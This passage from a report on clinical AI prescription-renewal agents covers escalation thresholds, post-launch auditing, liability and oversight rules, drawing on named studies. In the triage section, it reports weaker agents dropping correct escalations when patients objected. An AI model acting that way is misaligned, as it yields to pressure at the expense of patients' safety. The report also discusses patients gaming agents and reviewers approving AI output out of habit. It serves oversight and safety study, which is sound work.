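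Zhu and colleagues also describe software that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. It can fail on unusual anatomy, and sometimes draws an outline in the wrong part of the body. A clinician will probably notice a misplaced outline, but may miss one that is a few millimetres off. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* argues that a tool with more errors can be more useful if its errors are obvious. For the renewal agent, reviewers could look for subtle errors by auditing high-confidence cases involving drugs or conditions that were rare in its validation data. They should repeat the audit as the patient population changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) cites a survey of 49 healthcare agents, almost none of which had any means of detecting such drift.

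Rerunning a case may not reveal an error, because the agent can make the same mistake every time, as it often did in the West China Hospital liver cases. An independent clinician or a different model is more likely to catch the mistake, but the same cases may be difficult for them too. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment in which researchers ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance.

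Amoei and colleagues propose measuring shared errors by having clinicians and the model decide the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, about twice as many. Shared errors are the most dangerous for a clinic because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model will record the model as right.

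The proposal would be hard to carry out. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number. They calculate that even a model whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3 per cent of 1,000-case audits and 60 per cent of 20,000-case audits. A smaller clinic can still use the method to find and study shared errors, but not to prove that they are rare.

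The second opinion also has to be independent. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first. An AI checker that sees the agent's answer may be just as likely to agree with it.

### Omissions and lost information

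Omissions were the most common failure in the audit by Chen and colleagues. In the hospital cases, 42 per cent of the failures were urgent actions that the AI systems should have taken but didn't, and 15 per cent were diagnoses they settled on too early. A correct final diagnosis often concealed these failures. Of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 42.9 to 66.9) included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

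*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a patient with heart disease who asked whether anxiety was causing their chest tightness. The model discussed anxiety knowledgeably and mentioned the heart, but it did not clearly tell the patient to seek urgent care. A reviewer checking only for false statements could find the whole response reasonable.

Agents may also fail to ask the right questions. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), agents often processed administrative requests without asking any clinical questions, even when patients took many medicines. A renewal agent that behaved this way would complete requests quickly and rarely find a reason to escalate. Stanford's physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so a better check is to have reviewers read the agent's output only after writing down what it should have asked and done.

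Information can also get lost when a patient moves between clinicians. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* tested models on real conversations from an emergency department. The models often underestimated the urgency of referred patients when nobody in the conversation had clearly explained the reason for the transfer. An agent's handover summary to a clinician can also leave something out. To find such cases, one reviewer can decide from the summary and another from the full record. Where their decisions differ, the clinic can check whether an omission from the summary caused the difference.

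### When escalation doesn't lead to the right care

An escalation protects a patient only if someone acts on it. Staff at one health system left most of the Epic model's alerts unacknowledged, and patients can also ignore an agent's advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a study in which 53 per cent of the patients an AI tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or found care elsewhere. A clinic should record when someone opens each escalated case and when they act on it, and should alert a second person if nobody acts in time.

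A reviewer may also approve the agent's proposal out of habit. Agweyu and colleagues report that harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 Penda consultations, and that clinicians appeared to have followed it fully in 25 of them. The notes can't show whether those clinicians agreed with the advice or had stopped checking it. Approval of planted errors and very short review times are better evidence of habit.

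Even a good correction can be followed by a new error. Chen and colleagues took 150 points at which an AI system had made its first serious error and continued each case with different feedback:

| Reviewer's feedback | Error resolved at next stage | New unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Only "rejected, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

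Reviewers should explain their corrections clearly, but they shouldn't assume that a corrected case is safe. New problems appeared after corrections, though the corrections rarely introduced them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated. A clinic can check for this by auditing the system's first few decisions after each correction.

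### Loss of skill among reviewers

Physicians who mostly approve an agent's work may get worse at doing it themselves. Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this in 2025, from four Polish endoscopy centres that had started using AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Finding polyps is also very different from reviewing prescriptions.

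The clinic can't detect this loss from override rates, because a physician who no longer recognises an error accepts it. It could ask physicians to decide a set of cases without the agent before launch, and a similar set every six months afterwards. Fifty cases are too few to judge one physician, since someone who is right 90 per cent of the time could easily score anywhere from 41 to 49. Pooling the results of ten physicians would show whether the group is losing skill. If it is, regular work without the agent might help restore that skill.

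### Patient groups and patients' answers

A clinical AI system can perform well on average but badly for one group. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* describes a commercial algorithm, applied to more than 200 million people in the United States, that used healthcare costs as a measure of need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help. An audit that also used costs as its reference standard would have missed the problem, so reviewers had to compare the algorithm's scores with how ill patients were.

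Individual physicians are unlikely to notice such a pattern from their own cases, as *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* points out, so the clinic has to compare groups across its audits. Small audits leave these comparisons very uncertain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. The true difference could have been anywhere from 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

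Auditors can look for weak areas as they go. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested a method that directs more reviews to categories where it predicts errors. The test used an AI that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The AI agreed with human reviewers 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories. Over time, the method shifted reviews towards the worst categories.

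Patients may also learn which answers avoid escalation. When Utah's pilot began, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported a concern that people with addictions might manipulate the system to obtain drugs, but gave no example. The pilot's drug list excludes the most commonly abused painkillers and stimulants. A patient without an addiction might mention a new medicine, learn that a physician has to review his request, then start again and leave the medicine out.

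Experiments suggest that how a patient describes the problem can change an AI system's recommendation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted 13.3 per cent of the time when friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 per cent otherwise. Nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable. In *PatientAgentBench*, the weakest agents sometimes dropped a correct escalation when the patient objected. A clinic could look for patients who submit a second request within a few days with answers that suggest less risk, and check those answers against pharmacy records.

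### Do agents escalate emergencies?

Simulated cases let researchers test dangerous situations without putting patients at risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 versions each. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

That figure comes from only two medical problems, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The model's responses mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In another 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the model never recommended too little urgency. It seems to underestimate urgency when an emergency depends on how an illness is developing.

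The test format may also have exaggerated the problem, because ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier study of an asthma emergency. In that study, three leading models identified the right level in 0 to 24 per cent of attempts with fixed options, but in 100 per cent when they could answer freely. Two Claude models showed no such difference. Among the smaller models in the newer study, free answers made one more accurate and two others less accurate. A clinic should therefore test its agent in the format that patients will use.

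Scoring can also hide failures. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which uses cases from Nigerian primary care, the small model Llama 3.1 8B referred all 100 emergency patients for care the same day or sooner, so it passed when scored only on whether it had sent anyone home. But all 100 needed to go to hospital immediately, and the model gave 77 of them the less urgent same-day referral. A small model tested by Zheng and colleagues made a similar mistake. When it should have escalated, it did so only 10 per cent of the time and asked another question 70 per cent of the time. Reviewers can find these failures only if they score the exact action and its timing.

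Mental health emergencies need separate tests. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots recommended too little urgency in 10 to 22 per cent of responses, and no more than 40 per cent of their responses to a crisis were complete. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health versions of a case in which a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis message in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. A clinic could find this kind of inconsistency by adding harmless details to a test case and checking whether the agent still escalates.

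Simulated cases contain only the dangers their writers thought of, and simulated patients describe their symptoms more completely than many real patients do. An agent that passes tests on these cases may therefore still miss emergencies in real use.

### Incident reports and outcome follow-up

Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, but only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the agent and files a report. If patients and pharmacists report two of the 70 wrong renewals in the example, the clinic learns nothing about the other 68. A rise to six reports could mean that the agent has become more dangerous, or that the clinic has made reporting easier.

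Outcome follow-up can find failures that nobody suspected, because the clinic can link every completed case to later hospital visits, prescriptions and deaths. But researchers often follow up only part of the group. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, of which only seven linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had detected, so they could not show how many it had missed.

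Even a clinic that follows up every patient can miss the agent's errors, because most errors do no lasting harm and many patients fall ill for other reasons. Suppose one in ten of the 70 wrong renewals leads to a hospital visit, and 2 per cent of all 7,000 patients would have gone to hospital anyway. The clinic would see about 147 visits instead of 140, a difference well within ordinary monthly variation. It would be better to look for specific events, such as a pharmacy dispensing tramadol to a patient shortly before or after the agent renewed his sertraline.

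The published evidence on harm has the same weaknesses. None of the studies in the primary care triage review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI, but some were too small to detect rare ones. One covered only 126 assessments, which could include no serious events even if about one in 50 assessments led to one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* found that far more studies measured the accuracy of AI's answers than what happened to patients who acted on them.

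## Who may set the threshold, and who answers for errors?

Whoever sets an escalation threshold decides how many wrong actions may reach patients without a clinician's review. At a threshold of 0.98, the invented clinic accepts a 2 per cent chance of error in the least certain renewals its agent completes. The company that built the agent, the clinic, a board of clinicians and a regulator all have some claim to set the threshold, and each has different reasons to be strict or lenient.

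### What 136 prescribers want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them physicians. Few supported AI agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5 per cent, for refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex illnesses, and fell to 14 per cent for patients with complex illnesses. For new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs, it was 5 per cent or less.

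The survey then described "calibrated" escalation, in which the agent hands over a case when its confidence falls below a threshold. Of those who answered, 67.4 per cent said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without it. The question had no option for people who opposed AI prescribing altogether, and many of them probably chose the same answer, so the result doesn't show that two thirds would accept AI prescribing with calibrated escalation.

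Respondents also compared the safety of a calibrated agent and an uncalibrated one with that of an agent that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so on average respondents considered escalation based on uncalibrated scores less safe than no escalation. They could be right if clinicians become less careful because they expect the agent to hand over doubtful cases. But the questionnaire didn't explain calibration, so some respondents may have just disliked the word "uncalibrated".

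Only 5.3 per cent of respondents, about seven people, wanted the AI company to set the threshold. No single party had a majority. The researchers reached 59.5 per cent by combining four answers: a regulator, a regulator whose threshold clinicians could adjust, an independent clinical board, and a group that includes patients. The other options included the hospital and the clinician who would review the case.

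They also said what they would want to see when an agent escalates a case because it isn't confident:

| Preferred display | Several drugs are defensible | The agent has seen few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The columns correspond to the ambiguous and unfamiliar cases described earlier. Qiu and colleagues would hide the agent's diagnosis in both kinds of case, but most of these clinicians wanted to see the options in an ambiguous case. Their preferences don't show which display leads to better decisions, and lists of options increased over-reliance in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. The survey also explained why the agent was unsure, which a real agent may not be able to do.

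Finally, respondents rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible each of five parties was for a serious reaction to a drug that an agent had prescribed. In all four scenarios, they gave organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) a higher average rating than individuals (the clinician and the patient). The patient always received the lowest rating, so the individuals' average understates the clinician's rating. When LaRocco and colleagues describe each party's ratings, they make an exception for cases that the agent escalated.

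They conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know how confident the agent was. The evidence for this is thin. Among escalated cases, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points higher when the agent had low confidence than when it had high confidence. Escalated cases also differed from the others in that the clinician had agreed with the prescription and documented her reasons, so respondents may have blamed her simply because she approved it. One respondent wrote that providers should be compensated if they take on liability.

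Most respondents worked in a single university-associated hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The respondents also had an interest in who takes the blame, so a survey of patients or hospital managers might produce a different ranking.

### Four candidates

The vendor knows most about what its scores mean and how a software update would change them. A vendor with many customers can also collect enough cases to measure rare errors. In Utah, Doctronic wrote the escalation protocol that forms part of its contract. But a vendor may earn more when its agent completes more cases, and it doesn't know how many errors a particular clinic's reviewers miss.

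The institution that deploys the agent can measure those misses, its queue length and its patient mix. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), proposes that vendors make testable promises about a tool's reliability, the patients it works for and its behaviour on unfamiliar data, and that health systems check them. For example, a significant rise in calibration error after launch could count as a breach and lead the health system to suspend the tool. Kelly means a governance agreement, not a legal contract that settles liability.

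The objection to letting a clinic set its own threshold is that the clinic saves staff time whenever it loosens it. A small clinic may also have too few cases to test a threshold. In Utah's pilot, patients use the Doctronic agent directly, so there is no separate deploying institution that could test the threshold.

An independent clinical board could judge the harm of an error without profiting when the AI handles more cases alone. Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension and argued that the board was best placed to assess it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Pharmacists make a similar claim. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* calls for pharmacist oversight and local validation of any agent that influences medication. But a board doesn't have to staff the queue that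 a strict threshold creates, or care for patients who run out of tablets while they wait. Physicians and pharmacists may also want to protect their own work from automation.

A regulator can impose the same minimum on every company, demand data and stop an unsafe system. WAM's *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's health department plans later standards defining which activities an "AI clinician" may perform, what evidence each stage requires and the thresholds for evaluating it. Those thresholds would determine whether the system passes, but not necessarily when to escalate a patient. A national escalation cutoff would suit some clinics badly and could be out of date after the next software update. A regulator can also become attached to a project. Utah's AI office negotiated the Doctronic pilot and also decides whether it is safe enough to continue.

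Several parties could share the decision. A regulator could set the highest acceptable rate of serious errors among completed cases and specify the evidence needed to show that an agent meets it. The clinic could then use scores that the vendor has calibrated to choose a cutoff that meets this limit with its own patients and reviewers. A clinical board could audit a sample and order a stricter cutoff. Under this arrangement, a public body would make the value judgement while those with the data handle the measurement. The outside audit would matter most where the vendor also runs the service, as in Utah.

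### Mello's critique of the Utah contract

The physician who signs a prescription normally answers for it. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, examines what replaces that arrangement. She takes the pilot seriously because many patients struggle to get renewals, but she doubts that it makes anyone clearly accountable for errors. Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, according to Stanford FSI.

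Utah has given up professional discipline for the pilot, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the office and the state's licensing division that arise from the pilot.

The value of that right is uncertain. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts haven't worked out whether a company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a physician, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, which can help pay a successful claim but doesn't determine which claims succeed. The question of responsibility will become more pressing once physicians stop approving each renewal in advance.

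The contract also lets the office's director amend Doctronic's approved proposal after consulting the licensing division. The escalation protocol refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without giving their values, so it isn't clear whether Doctronic would need an amendment to change them. The company must report each month how many requests its AI accepts and denies, and how often physicians agree. A large change in a threshold might show up in those numbers, but so would a change in the mix of patients. A dated record of every change to the threshold, instructions and model would remove this ambiguity.

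Mello also points out a risk that the threshold formula leaves out. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so even a correct renewal can mean a missed chance to find another problem. A confidence score can't fix this, but Doctronic's proposal limits how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician.

### The AMA's framework

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It isn't binding. According to Kallur's summary in the National Law Review, its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Clinicians work through four questions, shown here with answers for the invented clinic:

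| Question | Possible answer for the renewal agent |
|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | It renews long-term prescriptions at an unchanged dose |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | The clinic's silent trial; a wrong renewal could cause a seizure or a bleed |
| What may it do, and under what conditions? | It may complete renewals scored at 0.98 or above, except for blood thinners |
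| Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? | Named people at the vendor and the clinic |

The AMA recommends frequently reassessing both the evidence and the agent's authority. An escalation threshold is part of that authority, so the clinic would have to justify it again whenever the evidence changed.

Under the framework, each party's accountability depends on its authority, its control, its knowledge of the risks and its ability to prevent harm. These criteria lead to different answers for the same wrong renewal, depending on what went wrong:

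| Why the wrong renewal reached the patient | Who had most control |
|---|---|
| An unannounced update made the agent's scores too high | The vendor |
| Managers loosened the threshold without testing it | The clinic |
| The agent escalated the case with a clear warning, and the physician signed it unread | The physician, or the clinic if it gave her too little time |
| Everything worked as intended, and this was one of the errors the threshold allowed | Whoever approved the threshold |

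The last case is the hardest because nobody made a mistake in handling that patient. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November the AMA adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. But an agent that is wrong as often as its maker promised isn't obviously defective. If the parties don't agree in advance who compensates patients harmed by such errors, each can argue that the agent performed as expected.

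The same policy supports laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. Such laws could reduce over-reliance by physicians who fear blame for departing from the AI's advice. They could also encourage under-reliance if they gave the same protection to physicians who rejected correct advice without good reason.

The AMA's positions are hard to reconcile. In June, it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In an exceptions-only arrangement, an agent decides most cases itself. The June principle seems to rule this out however good the evidence is, while the October framework would allow it with enough evidence. Physicians also stand to gain from limits on AI and from vendor liability, which is a reason to hear from patients and hospitals too.

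### Five levels of autonomy

A threshold matters more when an agent can act without approval. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of clinical autonomy to show when an agent gains that power. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What it allows | Renewal example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the patient's past prescriptions |
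| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewal |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription for a signature |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends it within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages treatment over time and adjusts it |

The level applies to one action in one workflow, not to a whole product. The same agent could be at A3 for hay fever tablets, A2 for blood thinners and A1 for dose changes.

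Liu and Liu stress the boundaries at A2 and A3. At A2, the agent prepares an action that is ready to carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before release. A physician who signs forty drafts without reading them hasn't given informed authorisation, so the arrangement is closer to A3 than it appears. At A3, the agent can act without approval of the individual case, so the threshold and the other escalation rules determine whether a clinician sees the case in time. Utah's pilot would cross into A3 when it moves from its first phase to its second.

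They also propose two documents. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under what conditions. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the particular deployment and to the risks that remain. For the renewal agent, the scope could allow it to renew sertraline for adults when the score is at least 0.98. The safety case could cite the clinic's successful test of 200 completed renewals. It would also have to state that the evidence was weaker for older patients, which might be a reason to keep them at A2.

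Changing a threshold would then change the scope, so it would be harder to loosen one unnoticed. If a condition failed, such as a limit on the review queue's length, the clinic could withhold the action, return it to a lower level or suspend it. Liu and Liu have applied the levels to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. They call for independent tests of whether people classify systems consistently, how much work the method takes and how it affects care. They also consider greater autonomy optional, so an agent that works well at A2 can stay there.

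### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software with a medical function, but not the practice of medicine. Decision-support software is exempt if it meets certain conditions, including that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on the limits of this exemption. According to LaRocco and colleagues, autonomous agents are not exempt, and the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. The guidance helps companies work out whether their agents need FDA review, but it doesn't give clinics a rule for when an agent should escalate a case.

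Utah's contract leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits. It doesn't settle whether an agent that renews prescriptions is practising medicine, which states regulate, or working as a device, which the FDA regulates. H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. Some states are moving to license such systems and require audits, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

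Federal agencies have plans that relate more directly to thresholds, though these don't yet create any duties. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) intends to work with the FDA on stronger monitoring after products reach the market, and that its roadmap discusses testing the competence of some AI devices.

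The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include much medical software. Developers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set an escalation threshold or require a clinician to approve every medical decision.

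Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, medical software in the EU has to meet the existing medical device rules.

### Twelve studies with no reported oversight after launch

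Rules about who sets a threshold achieve little if nobody checks the threshold after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and early testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

The studies' failure to report formal oversight does not establish that the hospitals lacked it. A hospital may have had a monitoring committee that the researchers never mentioned, particularly if their paper was about building the model. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, so at least one hospital had someone who was monitoring its software and could act. The sample of twelve studies is also small. Even if it were random, up to about 22 per cent of all such studies could report formal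 oversight.

The omission is still some evidence that there was no formal system for involving clinicians after launch. The researchers reported clinicians' involvement before launch, so they would probably have mentioned such a system. Yesil doesn't name the review, which makes it hard to check what counted as a formal mechanism. A follow-up study could ask the same hospitals who receives the error reports, when they last changed a threshold and who can switch the system off.
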